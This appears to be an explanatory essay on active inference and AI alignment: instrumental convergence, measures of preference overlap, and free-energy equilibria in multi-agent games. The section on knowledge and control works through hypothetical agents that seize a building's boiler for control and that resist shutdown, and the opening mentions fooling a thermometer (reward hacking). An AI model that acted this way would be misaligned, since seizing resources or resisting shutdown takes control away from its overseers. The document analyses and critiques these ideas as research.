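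One commenter doubted the premise, arguing that people do reward-hack themselves quite a lot, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The author agreed that reward hacking is the default and said the puzzle was why people don't do it literally to death. Another commenter asked whether two conflicting goals could simply be combined into one utility function.

The greenhouse example gives some support to that last suggestion. If we add a second thermometer that the heat pad doesn't reach, with the same accuracy and preferences, the heater's G based on that thermometer alone is still 0.447, but the pad's is 4.375.

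| How the agent uses the two preferences | Chance of choosing the heater |
|---|---|
| First thermometer only | 39% |
| One of the two, drawn at random for each action | 69% |
| Both together | 97% |

An agent that switches between the preferences does better than one with a single thermometer, but worse than a consistent agent that wants both thermometers to read "warm". The protection comes from a second measurement that is hard to fake. If one action could fool both thermometers, neither switching between the preferences nor combining them would help. The post presents its proposal as a hypothesis that still needs a formal or experimental test.

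### Knowledge and control as instrumental goals

AI safety researchers worry that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as knowledge, resources and staying switched on. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and in a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, Roman Leventov argued that active inference formalises it. Active inference doesn't fix how far ahead an agent should plan, and Leventov suggests that the natural period is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI system could be indefinite. Expected free energy (G) then adds up to infinity. Leventov argues that the agent can still improve its position by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans better. He therefore equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy.

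The long horizon is an assumption. Most of the agents described earlier look only a few steps ahead because someone set that limit. G also doesn't have to be infinite. In a discrete model, an agent that knows its A and whose unambiguous observations match C exactly adds zero to G at each step. When the sum does diverge, the agent must take an average or discount later steps to compare policies, and the choice of method affects which policy ranks first.

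The drive for knowledge has the strongest mathematical basis. G rewards information about hidden states and about the model itself, whatever the agent prefers. But this reward shrinks as the agent learns a fixed set of facts. By the approximation given earlier, the novelty of an observation with two possible outcomes is about 1/(2a₀), where a₀ is the count so far. An agent that goes from 10 counts to a million therefore collects only about 5.8 nats. Over the same million steps, a difference of 0.01 nats per step in how well two policies satisfy C adds up to 10,000 nats. Curiosity for its own sake matters less as the horizon grows, unless the world keeps changing, and most of the agent's remaining interest in information comes from its usefulness for satisfying C.

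An agent's curiosity can fade too early. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compared how fast information gain and estimation error shrink as an agent repeats an action. After N tries, the information gain is proportional to 1/N and the error in the action's estimated value is proportional to 1/√N, so going from 1 try to 100 cuts the information gain by a factor of 100 but the error by only a factor of 10. They proved that, in some environments, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has a constant probability of giving up on the best action before learning how good it is. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it suitably fixes this.

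They also found a case where curiosity has the opposite fault. An agent that is still learning how its internal states relate to its observations can prefer a worse action only because it produces many different observations. Curiosity doesn't make the agent reliably more capable in either case.

Control depends much more on C. Suppose the weather keeps a greenhouse warm 60% of the time. The agent sees the temperature accurately and can take over the building's boiler for a one-time penalty of 1 nat. It can then make the greenhouse warm as often as it likes.

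| Preferred probability of "warm" | Risk per step without the boiler | Steps needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | It never does |
| 0.90 | 0.311 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1.175 | 1 |

As Leventov's argument implies, a longer horizon makes taking control more attractive in the second and third cases. In the first case, the world already matches C, so no horizon, however long, makes taking control attractive. Whether the agent would take the boiler from someone else who needs it also depends on C.

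An agent's drive to stay switched on also comes from its preferences. Suppose its model predicts the outcome "off" at every step after a shutdown. If C assigns "off" a probability of 0.05, each of those steps adds 3.0 nats to G, and the agent has a strong reason to resist shutdown. If C assigns it 0.9, each step adds only 0.1 nats. Leventov likewise attributes self-preservation in living things to their preferences.

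*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) compares common instrumental goals with parts of active inference and finds that each can be described as curiosity or empowerment. But it adds empowerment to the agent's objective as a separate term, which would be unnecessary if minimising G already guaranteed a drive for control. It also acknowledges that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals.

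Philosophers have reached similarly qualified conclusions about agents in general. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many final goals, but notes that one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing the agent's final goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.

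Leventov also suggested that an advanced AI could come to believe, perhaps from reading the literature, that it is a free-energy-minimising agent, and could put this ahead of the preferences its designers gave it. If C is fixed and separate from the agent's beliefs, this new belief changes the agent's predictions but not its preferences. The concern is more serious for designs that let beliefs become goals. Leventov was unsure whether advanced AI systems would have to be active inference agents, and in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* called active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, though still useful in the way Newtonian mechanics is.

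## What does it mean for an agent's preferences to overlap with its environment's?

An agent that strongly prefers a warm greenhouse has a reason to take over the building's boiler, even if someone else needs the heat. It would have less reason if it also preferred that person to be warm. One way to understand alignment is therefore as a match between an agent's preferences and those of its environment. But most environments have no preferences, and researchers define the match in different ways. These definitions can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

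### Surroundings that contain other agents

An environment has preferences in the plainest sense when it contains other agents, each with its own prior preferences C. Murray-Smith and colleagues model a person and an adaptive computer program this way. Each is part of the other's environment, because the person's actions determine what the program observes and the program's displays determine what the person observes. Each has preferences and has to infer things about the other that it can't see. The program, for example, has to infer what the person is trying to do.

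The program normally exists to support the person, so their preferences should be aligned, though not necessarily identical. Learning is often unpleasant in the short term, so a teaching program may have to prefer exercises the learner would rather skip. An automated vehicle has to keep itself stable, which its passenger may never think about, and it should also take account of other people on the road.

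### Surroundings that adapt

An environment can change in response to an agent even if it contains no other agents. For example, people on their way to a café cut across the corner of a park and leave a faint trace in the grass. The trace attracts others, who deepen it until it becomes a clear path that records where people wanted to go.

Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, treat such a record as if it were a belief about the walkers. An agent's variational free energy, as derived earlier, is

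F = KL[Q(world) ‖ P(world | observation)] − ln P(observation)

To get a free energy for the surroundings, they swap the two sides, so that the agent's action takes the place of the observation:

F = KL[Q(agent) ‖ P(agent | action)] − ln P(action)

Here Q(agent) is what the state of the ground encodes about the people who walk on it. If the path makes the shortcut 80% probable, taking it has a surprise of 0.22 nats and going the long way round has a surprise of 1.61 nats.

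The swap is possible because the mathematics is the same for both sides of an agent's statistical boundary, called its *Markov blanket*. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) concludes from this symmetry that a blanket encodes the policies of both the environment and the object inside the blanket.

Constant and colleagues call the symmetry a modelling analogue and don't claim that parks and brains work the same way. The formula assigns expectations to the park, but these fall short of preferences because the grass doesn't choose actions to fulfil them.

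The agent in such a pair can still end up with surroundings that suit it. Constant and colleagues give the example of earthworms, which still have kidneys much like those of their freshwater relatives. These kidneys remove excess water, so they are poorly suited to dry land. A plausible explanation is that generations of worms built moist burrows, a process biologists call *niche construction*, and so had less need to evolve new kidneys. The worm still prefers to be wet, and it inherits soil that keeps it wet.

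### A simulated shortcut

In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) simulated how a path forms. Their agent starts in one corner of an eight-by-eight grid and prefers to reach another corner without stepping on closed squares. It always knows where it is, but it can see whether a square is open only by standing on it. It plans one move ahead, and each trial lasts 16 moves.

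The agent learns which squares are open by keeping Dirichlet counts, as the foraging animal did for scents. The grid has its own counts, which set the actual chance that a square is open. Each time the agent visits a square, the simulation adds one to that square's "open" count, but the agent doesn't know this.

As with the animal, larger starting counts make the agent slower to change its beliefs, and here they also make the ground slower to change. Suppose a square starts with counts of 0.25 for open and 0.75 for closed, so it is open 25% of the time. After four visits the counts are 4.25 and 0.75, and it is open 85% of the time. If the starting counts had been 4 and 12, four visits would have raised the chance only from 25% to 40%. Bruineberg and colleagues combined a fast-learning or slow-learning agent with soft or hard ground:

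| Agent | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-learning | Hard | Learned the open route that already existed |
| Fast-learning | Soft | Learned the same route, and opened up new squares that it never went back to |
| Slow-learning | Hard | Did not learn an open route |
| Slow-learning | Soft | Kept walking straight at the target and wore a shortcut |

The slow learner got its shortcut because it took so long to learn that the squares in its way were closed, while the fast learner treated a square as closed after one visit and didn't check again.

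Bruineberg and colleagues measure the *fit* between agent and environment by the log evidence for the agent's model, which they approximate by its negative free energy. Across 32 trials, the fast learner on hard ground had the best fit, even though the environment there hardly adapted. The same agent did worse on soft ground because its footsteps kept changing what it was trying to predict. The slow learner did better on soft ground, where its free energy gradually fell as the shortcut formed, than on hard ground, where it remained mildly surprised. An environment that adapts to an agent can therefore improve or worsen the fit, depending on how fast the agent learns.

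We can learn less about preferences from the simulation, because the agent's preferences stayed fixed and, as Bruineberg and colleagues point out, the environment only reacts and doesn't try to lure the agent anywhere. It also reacts helpfully because they wrote the rule that way. If trampling turned the ground to mud, each visit would add one to the "closed" count, and the ground would record the agent's habits just as accurately while getting in its way. A square with starting counts of 0.75 for open and 0.25 for closed would be open only 15% of the time after four visits.

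They expect a different outcome when an agent's environment consists of other agents. An agent with very confident beliefs would persist in its behaviour, and the more flexible agents would have to adapt to it. A good fit in such a group could simply mean that the others had adapted to the confident agent.

### Alignment as model evidence

In their 2024 paper on aligned agents, Da Costa and colleagues define one agent as aligned with another if its behaviour has high evidence under the other's model, meaning that it acts in line with how the other thinks things should go. For example, an assistant that completes tasks the way a person intended has high evidence under that person's model of helpful behaviour, while one that does something harmful and unexpected has low evidence.

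They define an agent's *well-being* with the same quantity:

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

Here d is the data the agent has at the time, and P is the agent's own model. Well-being is therefore measured in nats and is never above zero in a discrete model.

This definition of well-being is fairly plausible for a living body. Suppose a person's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a body temperature close to 37 °C and 0.001 to one around 41 °C. The normal temperature then has a well-being of −0.05 nats and the fever −6.9. Da Costa and colleagues say that the definition is fairly well established in active inference research and that equations based on it reproduce the behaviour of biological populations under stress.

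It works less well when what a person expects differs from what they want. If a neighbour practises the drums every night, then after a month the person next door expects drumming with probability 0.95, but drumming has a probability of only 0.05 under their preferences.

| | Log probability under the forecast | Log probability under the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Drumming | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| A quiet night | −3.00 | −0.05 |

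If P is the forecast, the definition implies that the drummer is well aligned with the neighbour and that a quiet night does harm. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by treating expectations as preferences, so one model supplies both. For an agent with a separate C, the definition gives sensible results only if P encodes what the agent wants.

Da Costa and colleagues themselves raise another problem. A rock lying still behaves exactly as a person's model predicts, but it isn't helping. If the person correctly assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the rock staying put, their average surprise at the rock is about 0.001 nats. If they correctly expect an assistant to do what they want 95% of the time, their average surprise at the assistant is 0.20 nats, so by this measure the rock is much better aligned.

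One could repair the definition by asking what difference the agent makes to the person's well-being. Without the assistant, the person would have to do the tasks themselves or leave them undone, and their well-being would presumably be lower, whereas removing the rock would not change it. Da Costa and colleagues instead sketch a robot whose own preferences are about the harm that people suffer.

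An advantage of the evidence definition is that the aligned party does not have to understand anyone. Da Costa and colleagues use the example of gut bacteria, which are generally aligned with their host although nobody supposes they have a theory of its mind. Unlike the rock, the bacteria do something for the host.

### Cross-entropy and direct overlap

Murray-Smith and colleagues describe a different comparison. An agent in their scheme checks how well its beliefs about future states agree with its own preferences, using the *cross-entropy*:

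H(Q, C) = −Σ Q(o) ln C(o)

The cross-entropy between an agent's predicted outcomes and its prior preferences, C, is the pragmatic value with its sign reversed. For example, if a heating controller predicts that a room will be warm with probability 0.7, and its C assigns 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold, the cross-entropy is 0.76 nats.

This comparison involves only one agent, so it shows whether the controller is likely to reach its preferred outcomes but nothing about the people in the room. To include them, we would keep the controller's prediction and replace its C with theirs. If the prediction is right, the cross-entropy is then the surprise those people should expect, measured under their preferences. This is close to the evidence definition, but it uses the other party's preferences instead of their whole model.

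A simpler reading of "overlap" compares one agent's C directly with another's, regardless of what either agent believes or does. No source has established this as the standard definition, and there are many ways to measure it. One is the *shared probability*, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Another is the KL divergence, in either direction.

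Researchers have also used "alignment" for related ideas. In *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021), it is a setting that makes a pair of agents favour their shared goals over their private ones. In *Interactive inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) measure the KL divergence between two agents' beliefs about which of two buttons they should press together. The agents started with the same 50–50 belief, so the divergence was very low, but they often failed at first because neither knew which button to press. Likewise, two agents with flat Cs have perfectly overlapping preferences but no goal in common.

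### When the measures disagree

Suppose outcomes can be good, dull or disastrous, and a person's preferences give them probabilities of (0.6, 0.399, 0.001). Agent A's preferences are (0.7, 0.299, 0.001) and agent B's are (0.6, 0.299, 0.101). Both agents give dull outcomes 0.1 less probability than the person does. Agent A adds that 0.1 to good outcomes, and agent B adds it to disastrous ones. The table also includes an agent with exactly the person's preferences and one that wants only good outcomes.

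| | Same as the person | Agent A | Agent B | Only good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared probability | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| KL divergence from agent to person | 0 | 0.022 | 0.380 | 0.511 |
| KL divergence from person to agent | 0 | 0.023 | 0.111 | Infinite |
| Person's expected surprise | 0.680 | 0.639 | 1.279 | 0.511 |

The last row is the cross-entropy under the person's preferences, assuming that each agent brings about outcomes in exactly the proportions it prefers.

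Shared probability is the same for A and B, because a shift towards disaster lowers it as much as an equal shift towards good outcomes. The KL divergence from agent to person differs between them. Agent B gives disaster 101 times the probability that the person does, which alone contributes 0.101 × ln 101, or 0.466 nats. The difference is smaller in the other direction, because the formula weights each outcome by the person's preference for it, which is only 0.001 for disaster. The direction from agent to person is therefore better for catching an agent that tolerates what a person would almost rule out.

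Risk uses the same direction, comparing the agent's predictions with its own preferences. Da Costa and colleagues say it makes agents cautious, because it steers them away from outcomes that their preferences give low probability. Agent B would also be cautious in this sense, but it would avoid the wrong outcomes.

The last column shows a more basic problem. Both KL divergences place agent B closer to the person than an agent that wants only good outcomes, although the person would surely prefer the latter. An agent whose preferences matched the person's exactly would reproduce the person's 40% of dull outcomes and one disaster in a thousand. Expected surprise ranks the agents correctly here, since it is lowest for the agent that wants only good outcomes, and lower for agent A than for the exact copy. The measures disagree because C can be read as target frequencies or as utilities, and copying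 the person is ideal only on the first reading.

The divergence also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If "dull" and "disastrous" become a single category called "not good", the person and agent B both have preferences (0.6, 0.4), so the divergence between them is zero. Agent A, at (0.7, 0.3), still has a divergence of 0.022 nats.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee similar choices either. Suppose all three can choose between a certain dull outcome and a gamble that ends well or in disaster. They will see exactly what happens, so G equals the risk.

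| | Person | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of disaster accepted, minimising G | 12% | 21% | 72% |
| Highest chance of disaster accepted, maximising expected ln C | 6% | 13% | 39% |

On paper, Agent A finds disaster as undesirable as the person does, since both give it a preference probability of 0.001. But Agent A prefers good outcomes to dull ones more strongly than the person does, so it accepts about twice as much danger to get them.

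*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) makes the related point that, for single agents, replacing the KL divergence with other divergences produces new families of objectives. A report that an agent's preferences "overlap" with a person's is not very informative unless it also includes the measure, its direction and the list of outcomes.

### Two clones and one meal

Even complete overlap doesn't prevent conflict. Suppose two clones each assign probability 0.99 to "I have the food" and 0.01 to "I don't". Their C matrices are identical, so the shared probability is 1 and the divergence is zero by any measure, but if there is only one meal, they will fight over it.

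The trouble is the word "I". Each clone's C is about its own observations, and the same observation means a different state of the world for each of them. Written in terms of the world, the preferences are almost opposite:

| | First clone has the meal | Second clone has the meal |
|---|---|---|
| First clone's preference | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second clone's preference | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The shared probability is now 0.02 and the KL divergence is 4.50 nats. Comparing preferences over states of a shared world therefore reveals a conflict that comparing preferences over observations misses. But comparing states requires both agents to divide the world into the same states, which agents that learn their own hidden states may not do.

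Even this comparison leaves out how much food there is. With two meals on the table, the clones have no reason to fight, though both still want to eat. Agents with very different preferences can also get along. If two people share a chicken, and one assigns probability 0.95 to eating the leg while the other assigns 0.95 to eating the breast, their preferences diverge by 2.65 nats, yet both can have what they want. Whether preferences conflict depends on which outcomes can occur together, and the two C matrices alone don't specify that.

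### Equal preferences, different beliefs

Two gardeners look after the same plant, and both have a prior preference of 0.95 for finding it alive next week and 0.05 for finding it dead. If they water the plant, it has a 90% chance of surviving in dry soil and a 30% chance in soaked soil. If they leave it alone, it has a 30% chance in dry soil and a 90% chance in soaked soil. The first gardener thinks the soil is dry with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2.

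| | Chance of survival if watered | Risk | Chance of survival if left alone | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gardener's view | 0.78 | 0.172 | 0.42 | 1.079 |
| Second gardener's view | 0.42 | 1.079 | 0.78 | 0.172 |

With γ = 1, the first gardener waters the plant 71% of the time, and the second leaves it alone 71% of the time. With γ = 4, both figures are 97%. An observer who saw only their actions might conclude that one of them wanted the plant to die.

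The gardeners can settle their disagreement more easily than the clones can. They can feel the soil, and if they trust the same evidence, their actions will converge. More evidence about the meal would not stop each clone from wanting to be the one who eats it.

### Shared models or shared goals?

Leventov, who linked active inference to instrumental convergence, thinks people working on alignment pay too much attention to goals. The future states in an active inference agent's plan are tentative predictions that the agent can drop whenever it replans, though they may look like goals. He thinks it matters more whether people and AI systems have similar generative models.

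He divides such a model into methodology (how to reason, including logic and ethics), science (how the world changes) and facts (the world's current state). If two agents agree on methodology and science, they can work out the facts together and should then arrive at much the same predictions and plans. Without that agreement, he considers trying to align goals futile. A system told to make people happy would have to rely on its own theories of what happiness is, how to recognise it, and whose happiness counts. If these theories differ from people's, the system and people agree only on the wording of the goal.

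The gardeners support part of this, since they have the same preferences and need only the same facts. The clones are a counterexample, which a commenter raised with Leventov. An agent and its copy are in an environment with resources for only one of them. They share every belief and method of reasoning but still have to compete. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said his argument should have taken better account of game theory. He also acknowledges that agents with matching models will usually need to communicate and coordinate.

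Even without scarcity, two agents can share A, B and D and have opposite preferences in C. For example, a burglar and a night watchman may have the same accurate model of a building's locks and patrols. Leventov's claim is less vulnerable to this counterexample than it may seem, because he counts ethics as part of methodology, and agents who agreed on ethics would already agree on much of what to want. But then his shared model includes shared values, and he hasn't shown that those values would follow from the rest of the model.

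In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) found that agents that learned to predict their partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma still mostly defected unless their own objective also included the partner's payoffs.

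## Do groups of agents with matching preferences do better?

Predicting a partner and sharing its goals are separate abilities, as the prisoner's dilemma agents showed. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor had already varied the two independently in *An active inference model of collective intelligence*, in about the smallest possible group.

### Two agents on a ring

The two agents occupy a ring of 60 cells. At each step, an agent moves one cell in either direction or stays put. It has to infer its position from a one-bit chemical signal that is more likely to be on near food. It can also see how far away its partner is and which way the partner last moved. It then picks the move that brings its predicted position closest to the positions it prefers.

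Each agent wants two targets equally. Both agents share the target at cell 30, and each has a private target, at cell 15 for one agent and cell 45 for the other. The agents also differ in how well they sense the signal, with a perceptiveness of 0.99 for the strong agent and 0.05 for the weak one.

A single number g sets how well the agents' goals are aligned:

log-preferences = shared goals + (1 − g) × private goals

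At g = 0 an agent cares equally about both targets, and at g = 1 it cares only about the shared one. It assumes the same of its partner. The experiment used only these two values, but because these are log-preferences, even intermediate values would have a large effect. If each target were 3 nats above an ordinary cell, setting g to 0.5 would make the shared target 4.5 times as probable as the private one.

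A second parameter controls how much an agent's inferences about its partner influence its beliefs about its own position. Kaufmann and colleagues call this theory of mind. They set it to 0.2 for the weak agent and zero for the strong agent, so that the weak agent's wandering wouldn't mislead the strong one.

They scored the group by imagining many copies of the pair, each on its own ring, and counting where all the agents were. The score is the KL divergence from the resulting distribution of positions to a bell curve centred on the food, so lower is better. They ran each of four models 180 times, three times from every starting cell.

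| Model | Weak agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| Theory of mind only | Faster than baseline | No better than baseline |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Better than baseline |
| Both | Clearly better | Best of the four |

Goal alignment therefore helped the group even without theory of mind, while theory of mind alone helped only the weak agent. Kaufmann and colleagues reported the group scores only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

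The combination worked best because aligned goals made the partner's behaviour easier to interpret. Suppose the weak agent sees its partner standing still 12 cells behind it. The partner is probably at a target, because the weak agent's model assigns a 90% chance to the partner staying put at its favourite cell. If the partner has targets at cells 15 and 30, the weak agent could be at either cell 27 or cell 42. If both agents pursue only the shared target at cell 30, the weak agent must be at cell 42.

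### How much can this model show?

The group's improvement came partly from how the score was defined. To simplify, suppose the group's ideal puts 90% of agents at the shared target and 5% at each private one. If every agent reaches one of its two targets, choosing between them at random, half end up at the shared target and a quarter at each private one. The divergence is then 0.51 nats. If every agent goes to the shared target, it is 0.11 nats. The group scores better in the second case, although every agent reaches a target it wanted in both. The score also doesn't count what the agents lost by giving up their private goals.

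The agents also had nothing to compete for, since both could stand on the same cell. The two clones with one meal would have had no conflict here. Kaufmann and colleagues describe alignment as emerging from the agents' interaction, but they assigned the shared goals and set g themselves, and left the emergence of alignment to future work.

They add that alignment can hurt in some cases, for instance by defining a target so sharply that it is hard to find. Too much theory of mind can also hurt, because a weak agent may fixate on the path of a partner who is confidently wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a common goal can make a partner more informative, but weak evidence about larger groups or agents with conflicting interests.

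### Free-energy equilibria

For agents with conflicting interests, Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, combined active inference with game theory, which addresses Ngo's complaint about strategic interaction. Each agent in their framework minimises the divergence between the trajectories it predicts and the ones it prefers, and those predictions depend on what the other agents do. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can lower its own score by changing only its own policy:

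Gᵢ(πᵢ, π_others) ≤ Gᵢ(π′ᵢ, π_others) for every alternative π′ᵢ

The definition has the same form as that of a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can get a higher expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis, develops the score in detail and includes a cost for departing from habits. In a game where everyone moves once, at the same time, the score is

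Gᵢ = KL[πᵢ ‖ habitᵢ] − β × expected payoff

and the policy that minimises it is

πᵢ(a) ∝ habitᵢ(a) × exp(β × expected payoff of a)

As before, β sets how strongly payoffs count. Economists already called this kind of solution a *quantal response equilibrium*. As β grows, the penalty for breaking a habit becomes negligible and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Hyland proves a similar result for games with many steps and hidden states, assuming that all agents know the game and one another's policies.

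In those longer games, the score also includes epistemic value and a term for *social preferences*. This term measures the gap between what an agent predicts the others will see and do and what it would like them to see and do. An agent can therefore care about others directly, but only if it has preferences about what they see and do.

### The river or the hill

Two foragers each choose between the river and the hill, and find food only if they choose the same place. The first prefers the river and the second prefers the hill. The table gives the first forager's payoff, then the second's:

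| | Second goes to the river | Second goes to the hill |
|---|---|---|
| First goes to the river | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First goes to the hill | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both have a 50–50 habit and β is 1. Let p and q be the first and second foragers' chances of going to the river. For the first, the river is worth 2q and the hill 1 − q. For the second, the river is worth p and the hill 2(1 − p). Hence

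p = exp(2q) / [exp(2q) + exp(1 − q)]

q = exp(p) / [exp(p) + exp(2 − 2p)]

The solution is p = 0.571 and q = 0.429. The foragers meet 49% of the time, slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin.

The next table shows what matching preferences would add. It compares the original case with one in which the second forager has the first one's tastes, so that both get 2 at the river and 1 at the hill. The overlap is the probability shared by the two foragers' preferences over the four joint outcomes.

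| β | Preferences | Overlap | Stable equilibria | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different | 0.61 | Each leans towards its own favourite | 49% |
| 1 | Identical | 1 | Both choose the river 80% of the time | 69% |
| 4 | Different | 0.04 | Both at the river, or both at the hill | 98% |
| 4 | Identical | 1 | Both at the river | 99.9% |
| 4 | Identical | 1 | Both at the hill | 95% |

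With β at 1, identical preferences help a good deal. With β at 4, the foragers with different preferences nearly always meet, although their overlap has fallen almost to zero because each puts nearly all its preferred probability on its own favourite. Each also has a much stronger preference against being alone, so once they settle on a place, both prefer to stay.

The last row shows that even identical preferences don't guarantee the best result. If each forager expects the other at the hill, both keep going there, although neither likes it best, because going to the river alone would bring nothing. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two places they end up at.

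Hyland and colleagues propose studying cooperation by comparing such equilibria with the policies that would minimise the agents' free energy jointly. For the foragers with different preferences and β at 1, minimising the summed scores would send each forager to a shared location 93% of the time, so they would meet 87% of the time instead of 49%. With identical preferences, they would meet 96% of the time instead of 69%. Even foragers with identical preferences fall short of the joint result when they choose separately, because each weighs the full penalty for breaking its habit against only its own share of the benefit.

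Every game with a single simultaneous move has at least one free-energy equilibrium. It is still unknown whether one always exists in longer games with hidden states. Hyland's results also assume that the agents' beliefs about the world are fixed, so they don't apply to foragers who are still learning about each other.

### Simulations of strategic games

Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, simulated agents that keep separate beliefs about each of the other players. The agents played games with several Nash equilibria, including Stag Hunt, in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the others to catch a stag. They found that the group does not necessarily minimise its expected free energy, even though each member tries to minimise its own.

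In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that, for agents with limited rationality and local information, the stationary points of their collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. This is compatible with Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' finding, because a stationary point need not be the lowest point. The theory also predicts that an agent's influence on its group doesn't simply rise with the precision of its senses. Bouchaffra and colleagues report that this holds in neural, biological and artificial systems.

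In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Albarracin and colleagues, inferring what the partner was like during play helped cooperation modestly, and only near the boundary between cooperating and defecting. A single round suggests why. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. An agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w exceeds 5, which requires w above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 5w exceeds 1 + w, which requires w above 1/4.

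The agent defects below 1/4 and cooperates above 2/3 whatever it expects its partner to do, so a better prediction of the partner can change its choice only between those values. Albarracin and colleagues also ask how much of their result depends on active inference, since any Bayesian agent that models itself and others might behave similarly.

### Sharing beliefs

Agents can also tell each other what they have observed. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) proposes networks of people and machines that pool their beliefs this way. Each agent updates its beliefs from its own observations and from the beliefs of others, which it can use only if its generative model at least partly matches theirs.

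Suppose two lookouts each give a storm a 50% chance at first. One sees dark clouds, which are four times as likely before a storm as otherwise. The other sees a falling barometer, which is three times as likely. Alone, the first would raise the chance of a storm to 80% and the second to 75%. If they share a model in which the two signs are independent given whether a storm is coming, they can multiply the ratios to get odds of 12 to 1, or about 92%.

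Because the lookouts share a model, they know what each report is about. Each can also separate what depends on its own position, such as where it is looking, from what is true for both, such as what it is looking at. Without a shared model, one lookout might call "storm" what the other calls "rain", and they would misinterpret the numbers.

Pooling beliefs can go wrong even when agents share a model. If the first lookout reports 4 to 1 and the second replies with the combined 12 to 1, the first might treat the reply as new evidence and arrive at 48 to 1, or 0.98. To avoid counting evidence twice, the agents have to keep track of where each belief came from.

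According to *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, any group of agents that seek evidence for their own models will come to share at least part of a model by interacting. The white paper cites earlier simulations in which this happened. It also calls for a common modelling language and a protocol for exchanging beliefs, and predicts that collective intelligence will depend on shared narratives and goals.

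Shared goals are a separate requirement. One of the two clones may lose the only meal by truthfully telling its partner where the food is. If the partner knows this, it has little reason to believe the report. Pooling beliefs works best when the agents' preferences give them no reason to deceive each other.

### Does communication align minds or coordinate actions?

In *A World unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) argue that cooperative communication serves to align people's mental states. They suggest that natural selection gave humans a prior belief that others' minds are like their own. People talk, point and ask questions to gather evidence for this belief, and doing so makes it true.

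Vasil and colleagues' evolutionary argument starts from situations like Stag Hunt. If half a stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 2 and hunting a stag alone brings nothing, a hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to join. Hunters who can align their goals and attention are more likely to take that risk. They cite an experiment in which preschool children communicated more in a high-risk version of the game than in a low-risk one. They also note that infants begin pointing things out to others at around nine to twelve months, and are dissatisfied if an adult doesn't share their attention or emotion.

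Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, reply that communication serves to coordinate action. They argue that it shapes which actions the partners see as possible next, and that what needs to match depends on the task. Two people moving a couch have to lift it at the same moment, but they can then carry it because they expect and do different things, with one walking forwards and the other backwards.

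The couch example also shows how much measured overlap depends on which preferences are compared. Suppose the movers must walk in opposite directions, and each gives 0.9 to the direction their role requires and 0.1 to the other. Their preferences about their own walking then have a shared probability of 0.2. If both give 0.95 to the couch ending up in the next room, their preferences about the couch have a shared probability of 1. The two clones showed the reverse, with more overlap in their preferences about themselves than about the shared outcome.

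The alignment view can partly account for this. Tison and Poirier acknowledge that the movers could share a high-level plan that assigns them different low-level actions. But people keep talking after they agree on a plan, and often give instructions such as "go forward, not backward". Someone who gives an instruction wants it carried out. A mother who tells her son to tie his shoes won't be satisfied if he merely comes to want them tied, and if he can't tie them, she will do it herself.

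The alignment view predicts that when partners have complementary roles, communication will make their mental states more similar, at least about the plan, and that they will need to communicate less as their common ground grows. Tison and Poirier predict instead that these partners will align selectively, keep different expectations where their roles differ, and continue to exchange directions whenever the task requires it.

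The experiments that Tison and Poirier cite support selective alignment. In one joint task, pairs did better when they converged on vocabulary relevant to the task, but worse when they copied each other's words indiscriminately. In another, looking at the same things could reduce performance. These results count against a drive to align everything, but Vasil and colleagues require only enough alignment to make cooperation possible. Tison and Poirier object that a prior belief in similar minds can't determine how much alignment is enough, or which mental states should match; for the couch movers, the job determines both.

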